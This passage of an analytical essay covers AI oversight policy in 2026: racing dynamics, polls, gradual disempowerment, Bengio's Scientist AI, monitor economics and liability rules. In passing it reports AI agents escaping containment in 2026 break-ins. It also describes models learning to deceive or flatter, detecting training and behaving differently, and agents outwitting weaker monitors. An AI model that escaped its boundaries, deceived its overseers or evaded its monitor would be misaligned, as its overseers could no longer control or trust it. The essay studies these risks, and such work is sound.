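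The usual defence of the executives is that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a term used in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose two companies would both prefer a slower race. Each can take the lead by speeding up if the other slows down, and will fall behind if the other speeds up and it does not. Both therefore speed up, even though they can truthfully say they would rather not.

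In 2026, the companies' behaviour gave this defence some support. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if it ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei called for companies to slow improvements when safeguards couldn't keep up, although in 2023 he had thought similar proposals made little sense. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him. Four rivals would be unlikely to ask for this if each felt free to slow down alone.

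Altman and Amodei's support for a slowdown would be less odd if they expected to profit from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that binds everyone may preserve the leader's position. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the related objection that small companies would struggle to afford compliance with the new rules. Altman and Amodei did agree to give outside evaluators access to their companies, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model's release.

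Some evidence also suggests that a company can stop by itself. Axios reported that Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. This shows that the company had more than one option, though a pause after an emergency doesn't show that OpenAI could sustain a long one.

President Trump had a clearer choice than any of the executives. He could have supported limits on all American developers, as their own leaders had asked, but he refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China also rejected Amodei's proposal, as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. Alberto thought China was too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the American lead. If he was right, the companies did face real competition, but the US government could have eased it and chose not to.

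### What the public wants

AI is developing faster than most Americans want. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

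Other surveys had similar results. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of respondents in February said "too quickly" and 2% said "too slowly". The parties are harder to compare because only about half of Republicans said "too fast" in the October poll, while 66% did in an earlier YouGov poll (2026). Democrats were more worried than Republicans in both polls.

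People can tell a pollster that human control is important without giving anything up. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a better question from December 2025, which asked voters to choose between careful development and moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten still chose careful development. But the question didn't mention higher prices or slower services, and someone who wants slower development may be happy for software to approve their passport renewal in a minute.

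People also use AI while distrusting it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that search and work are the most common uses of chatbots, but that majorities think AI is advancing too quickly and will put their personal information at risk. Using a product is weak evidence that someone agrees with everything its makers do. A person who looks up recipes with a chatbot hasn't agreed to let an AI settle their insurance claim, and an employee may have no say in whether to use it at work.

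So if the trend is a choice, it is mostly a choice by a few people. The public hasn't stopped it because people who want more human control don't know whom to vote for. In the Fox News poll, voters split almost evenly over whether the industry, state governments or Congress should oversee AI, and few people in the October poll thought either party handled the issue better. These surveys are all American, though, and don't measure what people in the UAE think of being served by agents.

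### A slide that nobody decided on

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society without anyone choosing it or any AI seizing power. Economies, cultures and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because they need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for work has stayed around 60% of it for over a century. If AI does the work, these systems will depend less on people.

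| Step | Economy | Culture | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps it useful to people now | Firms need workers, who spend their wages on things they want | Ideas spread only if people adopt them and pass them on | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate |
| Why people hand tasks to AI | It is cheaper and easy to copy, and firms with strict oversight fall behind | It offers cheap, personalised entertainment and endlessly patient company | Rival states use it, and it is efficient and obedient |
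| What weakens as a result | Wages, and with them the power to strike or boycott | People's influence over which ideas spread | The government's need to educate citizens or respect their rights |
| The worst outcome | An economy that mostly serves AI and leaves people short of necessities | A culture that people can't follow and that may manipulate them | A state that people can't influence or remove |

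Each change makes the others harder to correct. For example, a government might tax AI companies and give the money to people who have lost their jobs. Those people would depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on taxes from their work. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that are funded by oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. Rich companies might also spend money persuading voters and politicians that human oversight is old-fashioned.

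The argument is strong because every step can be reasonable. An AI may do exactly what its user asked, and the user may be better off, while people as a group lose influence. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to force many of the individual steps, so a firm might have no choice about its own step even though nobody chose the overall outcome.

Jedlička objects that they include only the feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The belief that AI is about to take over could also provoke a political upheaval long before it happens, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity". He thinks a smooth decline without opposition is unlikely, though he doesn't think the break would necessarily turn out well.

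Events in 2026 support Jedlička to the extent that they show opposition exists. AI employees petitioned the government, California sued OpenAI, and data centres became an issue in major election races. Opposition also ended the two welfare scandals in Australia and the Netherlands, but only after years of harm. That delay would matter much more if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people gradually lose the means to resist. Strikes, which ended many abuses in the past, don't work against an employer that no longer needs the strikers.

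Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that would help test their theory, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends unsupervised. If those figures rose for years while courts and voters kept reversing bad decisions as quickly as before, the theory would look much weaker.

### Whether losing control is bad for business

Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will mostly want to keep control of their AI. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity, whose effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it. In their view, poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable, so market forces will push people into jobs that largely involve directing and monitoring AI.

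Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture, became the leader in safety outcomes. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause commercial success here, but four companies are a small sample, and the two leave open how Tesla, which also took more risks, will fare. Regulators also contributed to the outcome by revoking Cruise's licence, so the example shows how a market works when someone enforces safety rules.

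Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies often race to cut spending on safety when other people bear the cost of accidents, as American meatpackers, mines and steamboat operators did. Those races ended once regulation made the companies bear that cost. They admit that this hasn't happened with social media, where recommendation algorithms may have done a lot of harm but it is hard to prove which product caused which harm.

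The insurer's unreviewed claims look more like social media than like cars. A car crash is public and the maker's name is on the car, whereas a policyholder who is underpaid may never find out that software made a mistake. In the earlier formula, the self-driving company faces a large *F* because its errors lead to lawsuits and lost licences, while other people bear most of the cost of the insurer's errors. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right about products whose failures are obvious and traceable, but too optimistic about other products unless regulators step in.

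Narayanan and Kapoor don't defend having a person approve every action. Much as Gwern did, they expect that the person will start approving actions without checking them, or that a less safe competitor will win. They prefer controls that take less time, such as audits, automatic shutdowns, reversible actions, and giving a system access only to what it needs. Like Barnett and colleagues, they expect step-by-step approval to disappear, but they think other kinds of oversight can survive competition.

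AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controls are enough even if its goals differ from people's. The 2026 break-ins support the second objection, since the agents got past the boundaries meant to contain them. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid uptake of AI in tasks with serious consequences. Programmers have since handed over a great deal of work to AI, and the UAE plans to use agents for half of its federal services. oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that even slow adoption wouldn't prove that AI is a normal technology, because its effects could be gradual only at first.

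Customers don't seem to have punished the companies quickly, either. Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins by its models by 9 September, and a week later Karpf described it as beating OpenAI, with two profitable quarters in a row. Customers may have admired the disclosure, or they may not have cared about accidents that hurt somebody else. The lawsuit against OpenAI will better test whether such failures become expensive.

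Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and its dynamics are different. A drone maker's customer is an army, and the families of people a faulty drone kills by mistake usually can't sue.

### A software company: mostly drift

None of the four views fits every case, so it helps to ask the three questions about particular decisions: who decided, whether they knew of an alternative, and whether it was viable for them. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68% while output per developer doubled.

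The chief technology officer set a target for output but not for review, although both were possible. Nobody seems to have decided that people should review less.

The company could probably have sustained a review target. At April 2026 volume, keeping review at 89% would have required about nine more reviews per developer each month, or roughly three hours if each took 20 minutes. Thorough reviews would take longer, and waiting for them would delay some releases. But the company set its own output target, and nothing in the study suggests that spending a few more hours per developer each month on review would have let a rival ruin it.

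Most of the decline was therefore drift, and only the automatic approvals that came later were a choice.

### Robodebt: chosen, with ministers less well informed than officials

The first two questions have clear answers for the Australian department that designed Robodebt. It could have kept its manual checks, and it had legal advice against income averaging.

The government could have afforded to pay staff to check each case properly. If each check had taken two hours at A$60 an hour, checking all 400,000 people affected would have cost A$48 million, or about 3% of the A$1.73 billion that the government unlawfully claimed.

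The department chose to remove the check, and the ministers chose the savings. Whether the ministers also knowingly chose the lack of human review depends on what officials told them. Barnett and colleagues' theory does little to explain these choices, because the software did simple arithmetic that had been possible for decades and the government was able to stop.

### Russia's V2U drone: partly forced

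Russia's V2U drone is the most plausible case of competition forcing people out of a decision, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. Still, someone in the Russian armed forces must have approved the V2U's reported ability to attack without an operator. It isn't publicly known who did.

Militaries had alternatives to letting drones choose their own targets. Operators can choose the targets beforehand, as Ukraine's did in Operation Spiderweb. Russia and Ukraine also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which jamming can't affect, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

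Russia could use these alternatives against parked aircraft. But when a vehicle moves out of a cable's reach under heavy jamming, requiring a person's approval may mean not attacking at all. Competition therefore forced Russia to automate the last part of some flights. Competition is a much weaker justification for letting the drone pick any target it finds. Outsiders don't know how often Russia uses the V2U that way, so they can't say how much of its autonomy was necessary.

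Russia also influenced the rules. Russian and American diplomats reportedly deleted the duty to check targets from the draft UN agreement. That duty would also have applied to any enemy that joined. Russia may have doubted that Ukraine would obey it, but if the report is right, Russia helped remove a limit on both sides and can't put all the blame for its drones on Ukraine.

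## 2025–2026: Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no goals

Several organisations described so far could have kept more human oversight, and a good enough tool-like product might persuade some of them to do so. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, is trying to build one. His Scientist AI would estimate how likely statements are to be true and explain why, and its developers would never train it to influence what happens. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

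### Intelligence without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two parts. A world model generates theories, including causal ones, that could explain the available data. An inference machine then uses those theories to give the probability that an answer is right.

Suppose the insurer asks whether a policy covers a burst pipe. The world model might assign a 60% probability to frost as the cause and 40% to slow corrosion. If the policy covers 95% of frost cases and 10% of corrosion cases, the inference machine gives a 61% probability that the pipe is covered (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1). A system that kept only the more likely theory would give 95%, which is far too confident.

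Bengio and his co-authors treat agency as a matter of degree, with three ingredients. Affordances are the actions available to a system. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning. Intelligence includes knowledge and reasoning. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, explains that LawZero limits only the first two and wants the system to be highly intelligent.

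Karnofsky's tool AI had few affordances, since it only displayed answers. Bengio thinks limiting them isn't enough, because training can give a system goals that its answers don't reveal. Developers first train today's language models to imitate human text, which may pass on human drives such as self-preservation. They then reward answers that people like, which can teach a model to flatter or deceive. LawZero therefore wants to change the training.

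Fornasiere and colleagues call the two parts a generator and an estimator. The generator produces hypotheses and arguments, and the estimator assigns them probabilities. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because a misleading argument does little damage if the estimator gives it a low probability.

### Separating what people say from what is true

A model that learns from ordinary text may repeat whatever people often write. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose relabelling the text before training, a step they call contextualisation. Nearly every sentence becomes a record that someone said it, with the source and date. Only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs count as facts.

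The insurer's file would therefore record that the policyholder wrote "frost burst the pipe" on 3 February, not that frost burst the pipe. To explain during training why someone made a claim, the model also has to estimate whether the claim is true. The policyholder might have written this because frost did burst the pipe, or to hide years of neglect. Similarly, a thousand websites saying that the Earth is flat would give the model evidence about the people who run them, but need not change its estimate of the Earth's shape.

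The labels also let users ask what is true instead of what a person would say. This works only if the model learns the difference well. The training data includes plenty of confirmed facts in mathematics and programming but very few in psychology or politics, so the model has to apply what it learns about the difference to those subjects too. In a May 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that if the model failed to do this, it would give less confident probabilities. Those answers would be honest but less useful. For example, an insurer that wants to know whether customers are telling the truth would gain little from a model that always answers 50%.

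Worse, the model might treat "X is true" as another way of writing "people say X" and confidently repeat popular opinion. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for this, for example by checking whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations. They have specified what contextualisation must achieve but have not yet provided a finished algorithm for it.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

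Suppose depositors trust an AI's forecasts about their bank. If the AI publishes a chance of failure below 50%, they stay calm and the bank has a 20% chance of failing. If it publishes 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 95%. A forecast of either 20% or 95% would be accurate if published.

If developers reward the AI for how accurate its forecast proves after publication, it scores better by announcing 95% and ruining the bank than by announcing 20%, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. Under a standard scoring rule, the average penalty for an accurate forecast *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 for 20% and about 0.05 for 95%.

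Scientist AI's developers would train it on a fixed set of past data and would never reward or select a version based on what happened after people used its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance.

The predictor can still estimate the effects of its own forecasts, because a user can ask what would happen if someone published a particular number *q*. The forecast is consistent if:

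q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

The right-hand side is the predictor's probability for the event *y*, given the information *x* and the act of publishing *q*. For the bank, forecasts of 20% and 95% both pass. A separate program, called the scaffold, chooses between them using written rules that people can inspect. A rule to prefer the less harmful forecast would select 20%. With that rule, the scaffold pursues a goal that a person wrote down.

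The formal definition uses symmetry. Let σ be a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in a future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ:

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

Here *Qₜ* is the predictor after training step *t*, σ*Qₜ* is the same predictor with the futures relabelled, and ν gives the probability that training turns one predictor into the next. Training therefore treats a predictor that would bring about heads exactly like its mirror image, which would bring about tails.

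Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance of going up equals the published forecast for any forecast between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could secretly steer the number towards 5 by forecasting 75% whenever the number is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above.

If a predictor is itself consequence-invariant, its forecasts at mirror-image positions such as 3 and −3 must add up to 100%. The predictor that steers towards 5 fails this test because it forecasts 75% at both. But a predictor that steers towards zero would pass, because it would forecast 25% at 3 and 75% at −3. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist. Most real events, such as a bank failure, have no neat mirror image, so the plain rule against feedback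 probably matters more than the formal property.

Under that rule, a company that sold Scientist AI would have to give up a common way of improving software. Companies often test two versions of a product on their customers and keep the one that people use more. This selects a model for the effects of its answers, much as YouTube did when it trained its recommender on what viewers did next.

### Why serious harm would take many coordinated errors

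Training might still go wrong and produce a predictor with a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a predictor could cause the kinds of harm they consider only by misleading people many times in a coordinated way.

They imagine a Scientist AI that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Severely harming 100 users might require it to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of possible predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

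Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and it depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. If a single flaw, such as a failure to recognise one kind of manipulation, caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be close to 1%. Hadfield and Koh warned of a similar problem when many copies of one agent make the same mistake.

The safety theorem itself doesn't assume independence. It states that:

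probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised predictors by how far their answers are from the training target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

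Training produces networks that would rarely arise by chance, since hardly any random network predicts well. But the theorem compares predictors of similar accuracy, so it only needs to assume that training doesn't strongly favour the dangerous ones among them. Bengio and colleagues find this plausible because nothing in the training rewards harm, and dishonest answers count as errors.

But nobody knows how large *R* and *C* are, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither is directly computable in practice. Researchers could show that *R* is too large by finding dangerous predictors, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is small. The theorem shows what researchers need to find out, but a buyer can't yet use it to put a number on the risk.

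Hidden goals might also depend on knowledge that the predictor never puts into words. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, said the system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. The design makes a goal harder to hide because the predictor can support its answers with plain-language statements whose probabilities must be consistent with one another. According to the 2026 safety case, a network could still hold beliefs it can't express this way.

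The argument also needs the following conditions:

- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions to steer the result.
- Developers train the predictor from scratch, since an existing language model may already have hidden goals.
- The ideal probabilities, given the data, would themselves lead to safe decisions when combined with the safety filter.

The safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, malicious inputs, mistakes caused by too little data, interactions between several predictors, or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the safety case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

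### Experiments and money

The safety case proposes experiments but reports none. LawZero's *Research* page describes an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models easily identified it, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers use similar disturbances in training, a model might detect that training is under way and behave differently. The result supports Bengio's worry about current models, but the experiment didn't test Scientist AI.

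Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero wants to train small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to retrain larger existing models with the Scientist AI method, which would be much cheaper but would lose the formal guarantee. He hopes deception will fall as the retraining continues, with no loss of ability.

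Measuring ability has already proved difficult. Bengio said LawZero had found that most openly available models scored lower on benchmarks after a little retraining on any data, probably because their developers had tuned them to the tests. So a lower score after Scientist AI training wouldn't necessarily mean that honesty had made the model less capable.

LawZero started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, an article in a Canadian publication, puts the starting funding at $40 million, probably in Canadian dollars. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców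 chrzestnych AI*.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, said LawZero was competing with organisations that have $100 billion. LawZero's new funding is less than 0.3% of that. Bengio thinks hundreds of millions of dollars are enough for a proof of concept, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions.

### How a short program makes it an agent

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that if someone asked how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an AI agent to do it. This is Armstrong's earlier argument that a competent tool will often recommend an agent. Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask only factual questions, not questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. Another copy of the system would block answers likely to cause serious harm.

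These limits should stop some obviously dangerous plans. But a recommendation to connect the insurer's claims model to its payment software looks harmless, so a filter designed to prevent catastrophes would probably not block it. People could still replace their tools with agents by following one reasonable recommendation after another.

The predictor doesn't even have to recommend anything. A programmer can turn it into an agent with a short loop:

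1. List some possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each one is to achieve a goal.
3. Carry out the action that scores best.
4. Give the predictor the result and start again.

Bengio, Cohen and their co-authors acknowledged in 2025 that someone could do this, perhaps for military or economic purposes. At the insurer, the program could get the predictor's estimates of how likely the policyholder is to accept €2,000, €2,300 or €2,600 for the water damage. Suppose the estimates are 40%, 85% and 97%. If the program picks the lowest offer with at least an 80% chance of acceptance, the insurer pays €2,300 on a claim worth €2,600.

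The policyholder loses €300 even if every probability in this example is honest. The design does make auditing easier, because an auditor could read the rule in the program's code, whereas a goal inside a trained network is very hard to find. But the auditor would need access from the insurer, which profits from the rule.

### Keeping up with systems that experiment

The same critic argues that Scientist AI will fall behind because the best way to do science is to actively seek information. Gwern had argued more generally that acting helps a system learn. The critic adds that observation alone often can't separate cause from effect. For example, houses with water alarms might have had more leaks because owners install alarms after a leak. To find out whether alarms prevent damage, someone may have to install them in houses chosen at random.

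A reader replied that some assumptions can help a model, such as that causes generally come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The critic answered that this would produce an index of human knowledge, not a scientist.

New discoveries often need new experiments, but the predictor can learn from records of experiments that people or other systems have run. Bengio says it could also estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce uncertainty, so that a scientist could run the most informative one. This answers much of the objection in medicine, where a trial takes months anyway. It is less convincing in software, where an agent can run many tests in the time a person takes to read one suggestion.

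Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models, because it has to reason in explicit steps and look for causes that stay the same when circumstances change. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably invest more in the approach if that were true. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that companies were too busy competing to consider a different approach. He has since published the mathematics, so the first reason no longer explains the low investment. The planned comparison of small models should be better evidence of Scientist AI's capability than the companies' lack of interest.

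### Replacing agents or checking them

A business could use the predictor in place of an agent, or keep its agent and have the predictor screen what it does.

| | In place of an agent | To screen an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A person | The agent, unless the estimated risk is too high |
| What the buyer gives up | Automatic results | Some speed, and harmless actions blocked by mistake |
| Main extra cost | Staff time for each decision | Running a second model |
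| Main competitor | Agents that finish the job | AI reviewers that companies already use |

Few businesses that already save money with agents have a reason to go back to AI that only gives advice. Wiblin writes that until recently the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that "the world wants agents". Screening suits these businesses better because they can add it to the agents they already use.

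The safety case gives a rule for withholding risky predictions, which could also screen an agent's actions. The system holds back if acting, rather than doing nothing, would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by at least a chosen threshold. Raising the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only about 0.1. A threshold of 1 would block the first action and allow the second, although both add about one percentage point. A buyer whose agents do dangerous work would therefore also need an absolute limit on the chance of harm.

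The rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe. If a policyholder's home is flooded, blocking an emergency payment may cause more harm than making it. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

It is unclear how large the screening model would have to be. When LawZero launched, Bengio said the model must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. In 2026 he said it would need less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm, but he also warned that an agent could outwit a less intelligent model. If the model has to match the agent, he accepts that screening could roughly double the computing cost.

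Scientist AI would also have to beat the AI reviewers that companies already use. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment. Suppose one in 10,000 actions by a company's AI agent is dangerous, and each one that gets through costs the company $5,000 and other people $20,000. Compared with a reviewer that catches 89% of dangerous actions, one that catches 99% would save 25 cents per action, but only 5 cents of that would go to the company. If the better reviewer cost an extra 10 cents per action, society would benefit from its use, but the company wouldn't buy it unless the law made the company pay for more of the harm to others.

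Banks may be good customers, since their own mistakes can cost them a lot. Wiblin also suggested the armed forces, and Bengio agreed that early versions would probably go to such high-risk fields. But an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic partly because Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. A screening system is meant to refuse some actions, so an army would probably insist on setting the threshold for refusal itself.

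Good screening could also speed up the removal of human reviewers. If the predictor catches most of an agent's errors, having a person check the remaining actions prevents less harm and is harder to justify. Removing reviewers may be acceptable when the predictor works well, but fewer people would be able to notice if it didn't.

Bengio no longer expects buyers to settle for a predictor. He told 80,000 Hours that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents", and that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is an agentic Scientist AI. The same network would choose actions and estimate their harm, and LawZero would train both abilities together so that the system doesn't learn to exploit cases where its harm estimates are unreliable. Bengio says similar mathematics can provide safety guarantees for this agent, but the July safety case doesn't include them.

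Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, described Scientist AI as an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents" when he announced the funding. LawZero's plans suggest that Scientist AI may eventually be a safer kind of agent. That could be very valuable if it prevents accidents like the break-ins of 2026. But such an agent could still settle claims without a clerk, and it might be very good at finding the lowest offer a policyholder would accept if the insurer told it to.

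## 2023–2026: Laws and liability meant to favour tool-like AI

Even a very safe Scientist AI wouldn't make the insurer keep its clerk as long as dropping review saves $2.20 a claim. A law could change that by making the insurer pay for more of the harm it causes or by requiring every insurer to keep a reviewer. But most proposals since 2023 target the few companies that develop the most powerful models, rather than the insurers that decide how many claims a clerk reads.

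### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence overlap

In March 2025, Aguirre proposed legal rules to steer companies away from AGI and towards what he calls Tool AI. He defines AGI as combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he thinks the worst dangers come from that combination, so his rules get stricter as a system gains more of these properties.

| Strong in | Example | Before training | Before release |
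|---|---|---|---|
| One property | A self-driving car (autonomy); AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins (intelligence) | No requirements | Depends on the use; possibly a safety case |
| Two | MuZero, a program that learns games by itself (generality and intelligence) | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | AGI | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and an off switch nobody can remove |
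| Any system above the computing caps | – | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap |

A safety case is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose.

Aguirre's Tool AI covers more than AI that only informs or assists. It includes an auction bot that places bids by itself, because the bot can do little else. *Engineering the future*, the chapter on tools in *Keep The Future Human*, still asks that people keep the important decisions. It also asks that any autonomous part come with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. But the programme mainly aims to prevent AGI, and it would allow a narrow system that makes payments and logs them if the system had a good safety record.

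Under his test, a system counts as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it carry out long tasks without much oversight, even if its developer sells it as a chatbot. This closes a loophole, but a short program can turn almost any capable general model into an agent, so the model behind the insurer's drafting assistant would probably fall into the AGI tier, along with most of its competitors.

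Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that others can't easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be poor planners, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Such an oracle would be of little help to a clerk who wants to know how much to pay for a burst pipe.

### Limits on computing power

Developers measure an AI's computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A US executive order from 2023, since rescinded, required companies to register training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Aguirre would require companies to report training runs of 10^25 FLOP or more and ban those above 10^27, a level no company had reached by March 2025. He would also cap an AI's running speed at 10^20 FLOP per second. By his rough conversion, that is the combined speed of about 100,000 of the Nvidia chips then in common use.

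He thinks governments could enforce these caps because so few companies make the hardware. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Manufacturers could build in a lock that stops a chip from working unless an authority keeps renewing its permission. The authority could also check the chip's location by timing its reply to a signed message. A chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

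A cap on computation changes the developer's incentives, because the developer earns nothing from a model above the limit if nobody may legally run it. The cap hardly affects the insurer, whose claims model could stay far below the limit, and firing the clerk uses no extra computation. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the cap limits capability but not autonomy.

The cap would also weaken over time. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If the same rate held for the most capable systems, an ability that once took 10^27 FLOP would take about a tenth as much after two and a half years. Regulators could lower the cap, but it would then cover more companies and more ordinary computers.

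### How much of the harm the insurer must bear

Liability can reach the insurer's decision directly. Let *s* be the share of the outside harm that the insurer has to pay for. It then keeps the clerk if:

p·d·(F + s·E) > h

In the original example, review costs the insurer $4 per claim and prevents $1.80 of its own losses and $4.20 of other people's losses. If the insurer must bear a share *s* of other people's losses, review saves it money only when 1.80 + 4.20*s* exceeds 4, so *s* must be above about 52%.

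That share rises quickly if the clerk is less attentive:

| Errors the clerk catches | Saves the insurer | Saves other people | Share of outside harm the insurer must bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1.80 | $4.20 | 52% |
| 50% | $1.50 | $3.50 | 71% |
| 40% | $1.20 | $2.80 | 100% |
| 20% | $0.60 | $1.40 | No share is enough |

When tired reviewers catch only 20% of errors, review costs $4 a claim and prevents $2 of harm in total. A law that required a human signature on every claim would make the insurer pay for review anyway. Full liability works better, because it gives the insurer a reason to improve review. If shorter shifts and a clearer screen could bring the catch rate back to 60%, the insurer would gain by spending up to $2 a claim on them. Full liability would also let the insurer stop reviewing once the AI made so few errors that review cost more than the harm it prevented.

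The insurer's decision depends on the share of the harm it actually pays for. Suppose courts award full compensation, but only one wronged policyholder in four notices the error, sues and wins. The insurer then pays for 25% of the harm and drops the clerk. It would keep the clerk only if courts awarded about 2.1 times the harm in each successful case, or if a regulator checked a sample of the files and found the other victims.

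Aguirre wants strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, so the companies responsible would pay for harm even if they hadn't been careless. A victim could collect full damages from any one of them, which would help with the "many hands" problem. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, and could face criminal charges in the worst cases. Developers could qualify for ordinary liability instead by showing that their system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably safe.

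The insurer would probably stay under ordinary liability because its system has one narrow job, so a policyholder would usually have to show that the insurer had been careless. This is harder if every other insurer has also stopped reviewing claims, since a court may look at normal practice in the industry. Drift can therefore lower the legal standard as well as the amount of checking. To reach the 52%, lawmakers would have to change the rules for insurers, not just for AI developers.

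Liability also works poorly for catastrophes, because a company worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it. Aguirre agrees that regulation has to prevent the largest harms. He wants liability as well because legislators could clarify it quickly, whereas the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, thinks existing law already achieves much of what these measures are meant to do. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. He may be right about attacks that make the news. California's suit against OpenAI should show how much of that exposure is real, but it won't help a policyholder who never learns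 they were underpaid.

### What liability insurance adds

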